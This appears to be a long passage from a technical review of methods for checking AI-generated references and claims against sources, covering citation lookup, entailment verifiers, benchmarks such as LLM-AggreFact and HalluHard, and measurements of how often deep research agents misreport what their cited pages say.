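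Szeider's system, MCP-DBLP, goes further and doesn't let the model write references at all. It connects a chatbot to the DBLP database. The model interprets a vague request such as "Devlin paper from 2018", searches the database and picks a result. It then passes only the record's key to the software, which fetches the complete entry from DBLP and writes it to the bibliography file. Because the text of the entry never goes through the model, the model can't alter an author's name or a page number.

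To test this, Szeider wrote informal citations of varying vagueness for 104 papers from DBLP and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 look for the papers in three ways. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Result | Web search only | DBLP search, model writes the entry | DBLP search, software writes the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Missing details or authors | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
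| Wrong details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Nothing found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

With web search alone, the model sometimes replaced an unfamiliar name with a more common one, changing "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad". With DBLP it made no such errors even when it wrote the entries itself, but it left out details in more than a third of them. Having the software write the entries eliminated those omissions.

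The test favours the system because every paper came from DBLP, the database it searches. The software cannot fetch an entry for a work that DBLP lacks, and it would copy any error in DBLP into the bibliography. The model also still has to choose the paper, and in 15.7% of cases it chose a different one from the one intended, usually because the request fitted several. The software then wrote an error-free reference to the wrong work, which would pass an existence check.

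## Supported, contradicted or not mentioned: comparing a claim with a passage

Checking that a cited paper exists doesn't reveal whether the model has misreported its findings. Catching such errors requires comparing the claim with what the paper says. Once the relevant passage has been found, which is a separate problem, software has to decide whether the passage entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither.

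### From sentence pairs to documents

A natural language inference model takes a premise and a hypothesis and returns three probabilities that sum to 1, for entailment, contradiction and neutral. It is trained mostly on pairs of single sentences, so it can be badly wrong when the premise is a whole article. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a three-sentence summary whose last sentence has no basis in the article. An inference model given the whole article and summary gave entailment a probability of 0.91.

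SummaC cuts both texts into sentences and compares every pair. In the example, the entailment probabilities are:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

One supporting sentence is enough, so the simpler version of the method takes the highest value in each column (0.98, 0.99 and 0.04) and averages them to give the summary a score of 0.67. The column maxima are more useful than the average for checking individual claims, because a summary with nine sentences that score 0.98 and a tenth that scores 0.04 still averages 0.89.

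Taking the maximum can also fail, because a single mistaken high value is enough to pass a false sentence. The second version therefore sorts all the values in a column into 50 bins and learns from synthetic examples how much weight to give each bin. Laban and colleagues tested both versions on six collections of news summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported summaries that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported ones that it catches. Guessing gives 50%. The second version reached 74.4%, the simpler one 72.1%, and an inference model that read whole articles 61.3%.

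Splitting the text accounts for less of this gain than it seems to. It raised the simpler version's score from 56.4% to 70.3% with an inference model trained on one standard dataset, but a model also trained on a newer dataset, VitaminC, scored 72.1% either way. Smaller pieces can also lower the score, as when Laban and colleagues compared single article sentences with whole summaries and the first model's score fell to 58.7%, because one sentence rarely supports an entire summary.

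### Verifiers trained for the task

The same difficulty arises within a single claim. Suppose the claim is that half the participants in a trial received tesprolane. The trial report states in one sentence that 412 adults took part and in another that 206 of them received the drug. The two sentences together entail the claim, but neither does alone, so a method that looks for one supporting sentence will find none.

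*MiniCheck* (2024) trains small models on examples built around this difficulty. A language model splits a human-written claim into separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination, and then a document that contains all of these sentences. Leaving out one sentence gives a nearly identical document that probably no longer supports the claim, and GPT-4 checks whether it still does. The verifier is trained on the same claim paired with two similar documents and opposite labels, so it can't succeed just by detecting that the claim and document share a topic. A second method starts from real documents and deletes their sentences one at a time.

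The paper also introduced LLM-AggreFact, now the standard benchmark for this task. It combines human-labelled claims from ten datasets (later eleven), including summaries of news and meetings, answers from search engines, and Wikipedia sentences with their sources. The best MiniCheck model, with 770 million parameters, had a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking the 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

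Writing out reasoning before the verdict seems to help small models if they are trained to do it. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a model with one billion parameters to give a short rationale first. It scored 78.1%, compared with 57.5% for the same model trained on verdicts alone. This comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because the verdict-only version scored 21.7% on a set of scientific claims, which is far below chance and suggests a fault beyond a lack of reasoning. Asking the base model to reason, without special training, lowered its score from 55.7% to 51.4%.

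In 2026 several companies released "decision models", which return a probability for each of a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. By mid-November five of them led the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard, with scores from 78.5% to 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report 79.51% for a system they sell, which combines two decision models with a general-purpose language model. They acknowledge that its 0.06-point lead over the best published model is not meaningful, because the 95% confidence interval is about two points wide.

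### What the scores leave out

The best score is only about four points higher than GPT-4's score in 2024. Faulty labels may be part of the reason. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 claims from LLM-AggreFact and three other benchmarks. They looked for claims on which a large model disagreed with the human label and gave convincing reasons, and had two people review each one. They found 117 wrong labels and 159 claims on which the evidence allowed more than one reasonable verdict, together about 16% of the sample.

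Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous claims raised the macro F1 score of OpenAI's o1 from 72.7 to 85.4. Macro F1 also gives both labels equal weight. A larger version of MiniCheck rose from 73.4 to 81.2 but fell from second place to fifth among nine models. The procedure somewhat favours large models, because it could change a label only where a large model had objected to it. But reviewers had to agree with the objection, and a verifier that matched every original label would have been wrong on at least those 117 claims.

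A single accuracy figure also hides which errors a verifier makes. Hobbs and Hinson compared their system with its three component models on 2,992 claims:

| Verifier | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision model | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Second decision model | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| General-purpose model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
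| All three combined | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

The first decision model and the general-purpose model are less than a percentage point apart in balanced accuracy, but the decision model accepts about a third of the unsupported claims and the general-purpose model about a fifth. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) reports a similar difference between the decision model Jev and GPT-6 Astra. Their balanced accuracies on 495 claims were 73.3% and 73.8%, but Jev accepted 46 of the 198 unsupported claims and Astra only 28. Jev cost about five cents per thousand claims and Astra $8.93, so Jev could still be the better choice where accepting an unsupported claim does little harm.

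As with references, false alarms can make up a large share of flags when errors are rare. In RAGTruth, the largest part of LLM-AggreFact, only 8% of claims are unsupported. The combined system flagged 91% of these but also 15% of the supported claims, so only about a third of the claims it flagged were unsupported.

Detectors score even lower on harder material. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains 660 human-labelled summaries, mostly ones on which five popular detectors disagreed. No detector had a balanced accuracy above 58%. The selection partly explains the low scores of those five detectors, but three MiniCheck models that weren't used to choose the summaries also scored only 50% to 55%.

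The low scores don't mean the cases can't be decided. *FaithBench* reports 56.3% for GPT-4o with a simple prompt. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports 79.5% for GPT-4o with a prompting method called FaithJudge, and 84.0% for o3-mini-high.

### Why silence differs from contradiction

If a reliable passage contradicts a claim, that is evidence that the claim is false. If the passage doesn't mention the matter, this may mean nothing. How much it means depends on whether the passage would have mentioned the claim if it were true:

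odds after reading = odds before × P(silent | claim true) / P(silent | claim false)

A study of how kidneys clear tesprolane would not mention migraine whether or not the drug prevents it, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the omission doesn't change the odds. Suppose instead the claim is that a participant died during a trial. If the full trial report would mention a death 95% of the time, and would never mention one that didn't happen, the ratio is 0.05, so a report that mentions no death is strong evidence against the claim.

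Many fabrications contradict no source, because no source mentions the invented drug, person or event. A checker that flags only contradictions will therefore miss them. If it also flags claims that the passage doesn't mention, it will catch these fabrications, but it will also flag every true claim that the passage leaves out. A contradicted claim needs correcting, or at least a note about the conflict, while an unmentioned claim needs to be checked against another source.

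Most verifiers return only "supported" or "unsupported", so they can't distinguish a claim that the passage contradicts from one it doesn't mention. *MiniCheck* merges contradiction with neutral because contradictions are rare in its benchmark, and later work has mostly followed it. The merger doesn't reduce accuracy on a benchmark with two labels. SummaC's second version scored 74.4% with only the entailment probabilities and 74.0% with the entailment, neutral and contradiction probabilities. These scores are little evidence of whether the distinction would help a user decide what to do with a flagged claim.

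Bao and colleagues use finer labels, which separate text that the passage contradicts, additions that are neither supported nor factual, and "benign" additions, which the passage doesn't support but which agree with common knowledge. In 21% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries, the worst fault was a benign addition. A verifier with only two labels would, if it worked correctly, flag these summaries just as it flags inventions. The researchers also added the label "questionable" for cases that remain a matter of opinion. Even specialists sometimes agreed no more often than expected by chance until they had discussed their answers.

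### Hard cases

A claim can match a passage almost word for word but drop a qualifier. If a passage says that tesprolane helped patients with chronic migraine, the claim that it helped patients with migraine is broader than the evidence. Seo and colleagues classified 68 verifier errors from their review. The verifier missed a detail of the claim in 47% of them, misread the evidence in 37%, over-generalised in 9% and made an error with numbers in 7%. These errors were unusually subtle, since each had first passed three automatic reviews of the verifier's reasoning.

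A wrong detail is easier to miss in a long claim. One part of LLM-AggreFact consists of news summaries several sentences long, of which 57 are unsupported. Hobbs and Hinson's first decision model caught 21 of them and their combined system caught 33. The combined system was the only one to judge 15 of the summaries correctly, and its sentence-by-sentence check decided eight of those. *MiniCheck*, by contrast, found little benefit from splitting claims into facts, probably because most of the claims in its test were already single sentences. Splitting changed GPT-4's score by 0.3 points and lowered the best MiniCheck model's by 1.4.

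Models differ in how often they notice a **changed number**. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) planted wrong figures in the output of a chain of language models and recorded how often four models noticed them at the first stage. Llama-3-70B caught 49% of the wrong dollar amounts and 71% of the wrong percentages. The best model, Qwen3.5-397B, caught 86% and 98%. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), an automatic detector missed 1% of overt numerical errors but 47% of errors in the size of a figure, though the sample had only 50 texts.

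A crude rule that compares the numbers in the claim and the passage is a poor substitute. Such a rule in Hobbs and Hinson's system caught 29 unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 107 supported ones. Rounding may be one cause of the wrong rejections. Whether "1000" fairly reports "1000.3" depends on the context, and Seo and colleagues class such cases as ambiguous.

Claims that depend on calculation are even harder to check. Rao, Han and Callison-Burch turned school mathematics problems into 2,634 claims, half with the right result and half with a plausible wrong one. Their own verifier got 52.2% right and MiniCheck got 51.3%, about the same as guessing. Extra training on scientific and arithmetic claims raised their verifier's score to 61.0%.

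A claim can reverse a comparison without changing its words, as in "Tesprolane worked better than placebo" and "placebo worked better than tesprolane". A verifier that relies on shared wording will accept both, and training can encourage this shortcut. When Rao, Han and Callison-Burch rewarded a model for correct verdicts instead of teaching it from worked rationales, it tended to accept claims that reused the document's phrases. On scientific claims, negation and time together accounted for 33% of their main verifier's errors. None of these studies gives a separate error rate for reversals, but the errors that Hobbs and Hinson's first decision model missed in the news summaries included swapped sides.

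*MiniCheck* compares a claim with one document at a time and accepts it if any document supports it. If one article says where a director was born and another says which film she made, neither alone supports a claim that combines the two facts. Joining the documents before checking gives the model both facts, but it still has to connect them. On Hover, a benchmark of such claims, the larger MiniCheck scored 74.9 and o1, with worked examples in the prompt, scored 85.3. On CoverBench, which adds tables and other complex formats, they scored 59.3 and 75.1. Seo and colleagues then trained a model similar in size to the larger MiniCheck on 25,200 synthetic claims that require several documents. It scored 81.0 on Hover and 66.0 on CoverBench, compared with 75.6 and 58.5 without this training.

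When a passage permits an inference but doesn't state it, checkers usually err by rejecting a good claim. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five automatic checkers on 11 datasets and found them biased against heavily paraphrased text and text that draws on distant parts of the source. Over-caution was the most common error of Rao, Han and Callison-Burch's verifier on scientific claims, at 41%. Hobbs and Hinson's system accepted only 71% of the supported claims in a set based on Wikipedia citations, while its first decision model alone accepted 88%. In a sample of its errors, the system had often rejected a fair paraphrase or rejected a claim over a trivial missing detail.

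Some of these cases depend on what the reader knows. One article in Seo and colleagues' collection calls a football club "United", and the claim calls it the "Red Devils". Only a reader who knows that this is Manchester United's nickname will find the claim supported, so the human label depended on who checked the claim.

Even with a correct verdict, the user may not know what to fix. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), models recognised 88% of texts with obvious alterations, 77% with moderate ones and 82% with subtle ones. They were much worse at marking the altered words, with an F1 score (which accounts for both missed and wrongly marked words) of only 39.5 out of 100 for moderate alterations.

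### Contradictions within one answer

An inference model can also compare the claims in an answer with each other, without a source. Mündler and colleagues began the study of such self-contradictions in language models in 2023. If an answer says in one place that a trial enrolled 412 adults and in another that it enrolled 380, at least one figure is wrong. The comparison can't show which, so a checker should flag both and quote them side by side.

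An invented study can be internally consistent, so finding no contradictions is only weak evidence that an answer is true. Apparent contradictions can also be harmless. An answer may give both 412 and 380 as the number of participants because 412 people enrolled and 380 finished. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of claims. An answer with 30 claims has 435 pairs, and even a verifier that wrongly reports a contradiction in 1% of consistent pairs would raise about four false alarms.

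In a long conversation, the order of the statements matters too. If a model says "I was wrong, the figure is 380", the checker should treat the earlier figure as withdrawn. Without a correction, later statements may rest on an early mistake, and the checker should report where that mistake first appears. Current models are poor at locating it. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* also tested them on records of AI agents working through tasks over many turns. The models recognised about 76% to 86% of the records that contained an error, but identified the turn in which it started in only 45% to 56% of cases.

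### When the sources disagree

A verifier can be right that a passage contradicts a claim even though another good source supports it. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, show how often this happens in one field. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions from memory, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini checked each claim against passages from four European guidelines. The researchers then examined all 606 of the verifier's "refuted" verdicts:

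| What the audit found | Verdicts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim was a real error | 284 | 47% |
| The verifier was wrong | 235 | 39% |
| Sources differed | 50 | 8% |
| Versions of a guideline differed | 37 | 6% |

The verifier's own mistakes were the larger problem, but in one case in seven the cause was the choice of source. European cardiology guidelines change every few years, so a model may give a recommendation that was correct when its training text was published. Calling this a fabrication would be misleading, but a doctor still needs to know that the advice is out of date.

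The distinction also matters if software then rewrites whatever the verifier rejects. Masimov and colleagues found that rewriting reduced the share of genuine errors in the final answers to 1.7%, but that it had introduced 35% of the remaining errors.

*MiniCheck*'s rule for several documents would hide disagreements between sources. Suppose one paper entails a claim with probability 0.95 and another contradicts it with probability 0.97. The rule would accept the claim because it checks only for support, which the first paper provides. A better checker would report the strongest support and the strongest contradiction separately, with the date and version of each source.

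When sources conflict, counting those on each side is unreliable, because ten articles may repeat the same press release. Hobbs and Hinson's system is designed to count evidence with a common origin once and to give better sources more weight. But they had to switch off its weighing of multiple sources for the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, which supplies only one text per claim. Scores on that benchmark therefore don't measure how a verifier handles conflicting sources.

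Sometimes the wording of the claim resolves the conflict. Suppose the 2019 paper on tesprolane did report a 38% reduction in migraine days, and a larger trial in 2024 found no effect. The later trial doesn't contradict the claim "A 2019 trial reported a 38% reduction", because the earlier trial did report that. The claim "Tesprolane reduces migraine days by 38%" has one source for it and a stronger one against it, but a checker that reads only the cited paper will mark it as supported.

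## Does the cited source say it? Following a citation to the full text

The verifiers in the last section received the right passage together with the claim. A citation in a model's answer usually names a whole paper, court opinion or web page, so a support check has to open the source and find the relevant part before judging the claim. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an error that can only be found by reading the source. A model stated that SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge, and cited the correct paper with the correct details. The reference would pass an existence check, but the cited paper emphasizes that SimpleQA's answers should not change over time.

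### From the answer to the evidence

A support check starts by pairing each claim with the citation that should back it. This is easy when every sentence has its own link, but models often put one link after several sentences. Suppose a model writes "Tesprolane went on sale in 2021. It cuts monthly migraine days by 38%" and then links to the 2019 trial report. The report can support the second sentence but not the first, which describes a later event. The parser in *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) would apply the link to both sentences, so the first would count as a failed citation even though the link probably belongs only to the second. Fan and colleagues extract a claim only if the answer clearly ties it to a reference, and they skip works that appear only in a list at the end. Their rule produces fewer false pairs but leaves more of the answer unchecked.

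Software then fetches the source. It has to handle pages that a browser assembles from scripts and convert PDFs to plain text. The text is often too long to pass to a language model whole. Fan and colleagues split it into blocks and use an embedding model to select the most relevant ones, up to about 1,500 words. Onweller and colleagues cut the source to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, before a language model judges whether it is on topic. That much text can hold an abstract and part of an introduction, but it would rarely include a number from a table later in the paper.

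The last step is to compare the claim with the source, which a trained verifier or a general language model can do. Fan and colleagues ask for separate verdicts on the reference and the content. The reference passes only if every citation detail in the answer, including page numbers, matches a real record, and the content passes only if the source supports every part of the claim.

In a deep research system, the error may arise long before the final report. One program may summarize search results, a second merge the summaries and a third write the text. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) proposes checking each program's output against that program's own inputs, which are assumed to be correct. The check tests whether the output is faithful to those inputs and whether every statement still has the citations that came with it. If the summary correctly links the 38% figure to the trial, but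 the writing program attaches the trial's citation to a sentence about side effects, the writing program made the error. Because the check doesn't count a bad summary against the programs that come after it, someone has to run it on every program in the chain.

### Citation recall and citation precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced two measures that later work has largely kept or adapted. They are part of a benchmark called ALCE, in which a model answers questions from a fixed collection of 100-word passages and may cite up to three passages per sentence. TRUE, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters, evaluates the citations.

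A sentence has a citation recall of 1 if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, joined together, entail it. Otherwise its recall is 0. An answer's recall is the average over its sentences.

Citation precision is the average of the scores given to individual citations. A citation scores 0 if its sentence has a recall of 0 or if the citation is irrelevant, meaning that the cited passage doesn't entail the sentence by itself and the sentence's other citations entail it without that passage. All other citations score 1.

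Suppose a model writes five sentences about tesprolane. Passage A says 412 adults took part in the trial, and passage B says 206 of them received the drug.

| Sentence | Cites | Do the passages entail it? | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trial enrolled 412 adults | A | Yes | 1 | A: 1 |
| Half of them received the drug | A, B | Only together | 1 | A: 1, B: 1 |
| The drug cut migraine days by 38% | A, C | C does, A doesn't | 1 | A: 0, C: 1 |
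| Nobody had serious side effects | D | No | 0 | D: 0 |
| Doctors now prescribe it first | None | – | 0 | – |

Three of the five sentences have support, so recall is 0.60. Four of the six citations count as good, so precision is 0.67. If two passages each entail the same sentence, both score 1, because Gao and colleagues didn't want to penalize redundant sources. Readers may welcome a second source for medical advice, for example.

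Both measures are all-or-nothing. If a passage backs three of a sentence's four facts, the sentence gets a recall of 0, and every citation attached to it also scores 0. ALiiCE, a later method described in *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), splits sentences into claims and scores each claim separately. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) also objects that some sentences need no citation and that the definition of an irrelevant citation can penalize answers that cite generously.

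*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a language model to decide whether an uncited sentence needed a citation, and gives the sentence a recall of 0 only if it did. Numbers, comparisons and concrete factual claims need a citation, while introductory phrases and summaries of claims already cited do not. For precision, a passage only has to support some of the sentence's key points. The same answer will usually get a higher precision under this rule than under ALCE's, so figures from the two can't be compared directly.

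On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT had a recall of 73.6% and a precision of 72.5% when given five retrieved passages with each question. Sampling four answers and keeping the one with the highest recall raised recall to 84.8%. Part of that gain is automatic because the same measure was used to select and score the answers, but human raters also found the citations better. On ELI5, a set of "how" and "why" questions from Reddit, about half of the answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 lacked full support.

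Gao and colleagues also show that a system can get nearly perfect citation scores by copying the first two sentences of the top search result and citing it. Such an answer is faithful to its source but leaves out much of what the question asked for, so they score correctness separately.

### Real references, wrong content

ALCE's models could cite only the passages they received, but HalluHard, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, lets a model cite any source, which the judge must then find. It appeared in February 2026 and has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Two hundred of the legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues' 2025 study of commercial AI tools for legal research. The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of these papers have 5 to 30 citations, and half have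 more than 1,000.

Each conversation has three turns. The model answers an opening question and then two follow-ups, each written by another language model that has read the conversation so far. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. To save money, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each field except programming and sampled five claims from each answer, which gives up to 1,500 claims per model and field.

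For each claim, a language model plans web searches for up to five rounds, stopping early if the evidence is sufficient. Each round returns five results, and the model can open up to two web pages and one PDF. If the judge still can't decide, the claim goes to a model that does its own web search. A claim counts as a hallucination if either the reference or the content fails its check. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so a judge inspects each answer as a whole for packages, functions and installation commands that don't exist.

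The table gives the hallucination rates of the two models that the researchers tested both with and without web search.

| Field | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, web search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
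| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search helped most in research and medicine. It made GPT-5.2-thinking slightly worse on law and Claude slightly worse on programming.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report the two kinds of failure separately. They count a claim whose reference fails as a content failure too, because there is no verified source to compare it with, so the content figures include the reference failures. The last column below, calculated from the published rates, leaves these out. It gives the share of claims with a correct reference that were not fully supported by the source.

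| Model | Reference fails | Content fails | Content fails despite a correct reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 24% |

With web search, both models nearly always cited a real work correctly. But in about half of these cases, GPT-5.2-thinking still attributed something to the work that wasn't fully in the text, and Claude did so in about a quarter. Checking only that the cited work exists would not catch these errors.

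The standard is strict, so these rates don't measure outright invention. A claim with four correct details and one embellishment fails. The judge also rejected a reference to a physics article because the answer gave its pages as 637–644 and the publisher's record lists 637–645.

The gap between the two models may partly come from the sources they chose. Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, and GPT cited more research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they retrieved, so GPT may often have seen only an abstract or a search result for the papers it cited. If so, a model that cites sources that are easy to open will look more reliable on this benchmark than one that cites original research.

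In the three fields that require citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on, partly because models repeat their own mistakes. Between 4% and 20% of the wrong references in the first answers to research questions reappeared in later turns, and GPT-5.2 had the highest share (34 of 166). In programming, the rates fell, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

Reasoning before answering helped GPT-5.2, but more effort did not always help more. On legal questions, its rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium effort and 25.7% with high effort. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Models that reasoned longer also cited more works and made more claims, which gave them more chances to make errors.

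In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, models tended to abstain when asked about invented artworks and papers, but often gave wrong answers about obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training text contains just enough about an obscure work to make a guess worthwhile, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about why models guess. The results also suggest that tests with invented subjects overstate how cautious models are about obscure real ones.

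### Full texts against search snippets

Before HalluHard, most evaluations of long answers relied on the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024. As Fan and colleagues describe it, SAFE splits an answer into self-contained claims and has a language model write a Google query for each. The model sees the results, writes another query, and repeats this for five rounds. It then decides whether the results support the claim.

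SAFE checks claims against search-result snippets, not the full pages. This works for well-known facts but can fail for details deep inside a document. One claim in the comparison was that certain leptoquarks (hypothetical particles) could contribute to a rare particle decay, with a 2016 review cited as the source. SAFE rejected the claim because the snippets showed only that the review was about leptoquarks, but the full text discusses this exact decay. Missing text of this kind caused about half of the cases in which SAFE was wrong about content and HalluHard's judge was right.

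SAFE also wasn't designed to follow citations. It looks for support anywhere in the search results, so it can mark a true claim as supported even if the cited source never mentions the subject.

To compare the judges with people, two postgraduate students checked the claims in ten answers to research questions. The table shows how often the verdicts agreed.

| Comparison | Reference | Content |
|---|---|---|
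| One student and the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge and the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search and the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE and the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The ten answers contained only about 120 claims, and the students spent around ten hours on them. The six-point difference on content between HalluHard's judge and SAFE amounts to about seven claims, so it could be due to chance. The leptoquark case is better evidence for reading full texts than the percentages are. HalluHard's judge cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model with web search.

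In a second test, one person reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts on legal claims and agreed with 94% of those on references and 86% of those on content. The reviewer was confirming or rejecting the judge's verdicts, which tends to produce more agreement than judging from scratch.

Most disagreements about content concerned how strictly to read. One answer said that a book by Carol Dweck recommends guiding struggling students with questions, and added sample questions for a physics class. HalluHard's judge rejected the claim because the sample questions aren't in the book. The students who reviewed the claim accepted it as a fair application of Dweck's ideas. HalluHard's judge made the opposite error with a court ruling on the trademark "Fish-Fri". It accepted a claim that the court had laid down a general rule about puns in trademarks, but the human reviewer found no such rule in the opinion.

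The judge's 12% error rate can noticeably shift the measured rates. If the judge were wrong equally often about supported and unsupported claims, Claude's measured content failure rate of 29.5% would correspond to a true rate of about 23%, while GPT-5.2-thinking's 51.6% would hardly change. Nobody has measured whether the judge errs equally often on both kinds of claim, so the ranking of the two models is more trustworthy than either figure.

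### Deep research agents

Onweller and colleagues, at the consulting firm PwC, tested 14 models as deep research agents. Each agent searched the web and wrote a report with links. For every claim and its link, the researchers checked whether the link opens, whether the page is on the same topic, and whether it supports the facts in the claim. A claim fails the third check if the page contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves the matter uncertain. The table shows seven of the models.

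| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Between a quarter and three fifths of the claims fail when someone compares them with the cited page. A reader may well miss this, because the link almost always opens a working page about the right subject and they may check no further. Newer models did not consistently do better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 58.7%, up from 51.8% for Sonnet 4.5, but Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2.

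These results roughly match HalluHard's, although the questions and judges were different. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 23% of claims in this study and on 29.5% of the claims about research in HalluHard. GPT-5.2 failed on 41% in this study, and its thinking version failed on 51.6% in HalluHard. Both studies predate models such as GPT-6 Astra, so neither measures how often current systems misreport their sources.

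The exact percentages should be treated with some caution. The parser's rule for shared links probably creates some failures that a human reader would not count. To calibrate the judge, the researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they do not report how often they agreed with it. They also describe a set of 130 questions, but each model appears to have answered only 30, because the share of questions for which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth (83.3%, 96.7% and so on).

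Onweller and colleagues then varied the number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the agents could make. The table gives the share of claims that the cited page supported.

| Tool calls allowed | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

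When either model searched more, the pages it cited supported its claims less well, though the links still worked and the pages were still on topic. The researchers attribute this to information overload. An agent that has read a hundred pages is more likely to mix up which page a claim came from.

That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. An agent that searches more probably also writes longer reports, with more sentences that combine several sources or share one link, and the parser would handle those badly. Some settings may also rest on few citations. Claude's figures for 50 calls match what a sample of 49 would give. GPT-5.4's scores also clearly vary between runs. In the main test, where frontier models made 73 or more tool calls, it scored 47.7%, well above its scores at similar depths here. Claude's downward trend is steady enough to take seriously, but the size of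 GPT-5.4's drop is much less certain.

### What a support check leaves open

A claim can match its source and still be false. If the 2019 trial reported a 38% reduction because of a data error, every support check will pass the claim. A false claim will also pass if it matches an error on a web page that a language model wrote and nobody checked. None of the checks described here tests whether a person wrote the source. Choosing better sources helps to some extent. Fan and colleagues instruct their judge to prefer official court websites and to use established legal databases as secondary confirmation, which makes it more likely that the judge has the real text of a ruling. An answer that attributes the 38% to the 2019 trial accurately describes what the trial reported, but a patient who wants to know whether the drug works still needs other evidence.

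A system can also write its answer from memory and look for citations afterwards. Gao and colleagues tested this by having ChatGPT answer the ASQA questions without any passages, then using a retrieval program to attach the best-matching passage to each sentence. The answers contained nearly as many of the expected facts as answers written from passages (38.3% against 40.4%), but citation recall was only 26.7%, compared with 73.6%. Most sentences therefore had a citation that looked relevant but didn't support them.

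This early, crude version of the technique picked the most similar passage without testing whether it entailed the sentence. A better version could check several candidates with a verifier and, if none supports the sentence, delete it or mark it as uncited. A passage that entails a claim is useful to a reader no matter when the software found it.

Selective citation remains a problem. Software that searches for evidence supporting the 38% figure may find one small trial and pass over a larger one that found no effect. A support check can't detect this because it compares the claim only with the cited source. The remedies are to retrieve sources before writing, or to search for contradicting evidence as well as supporting evidence.

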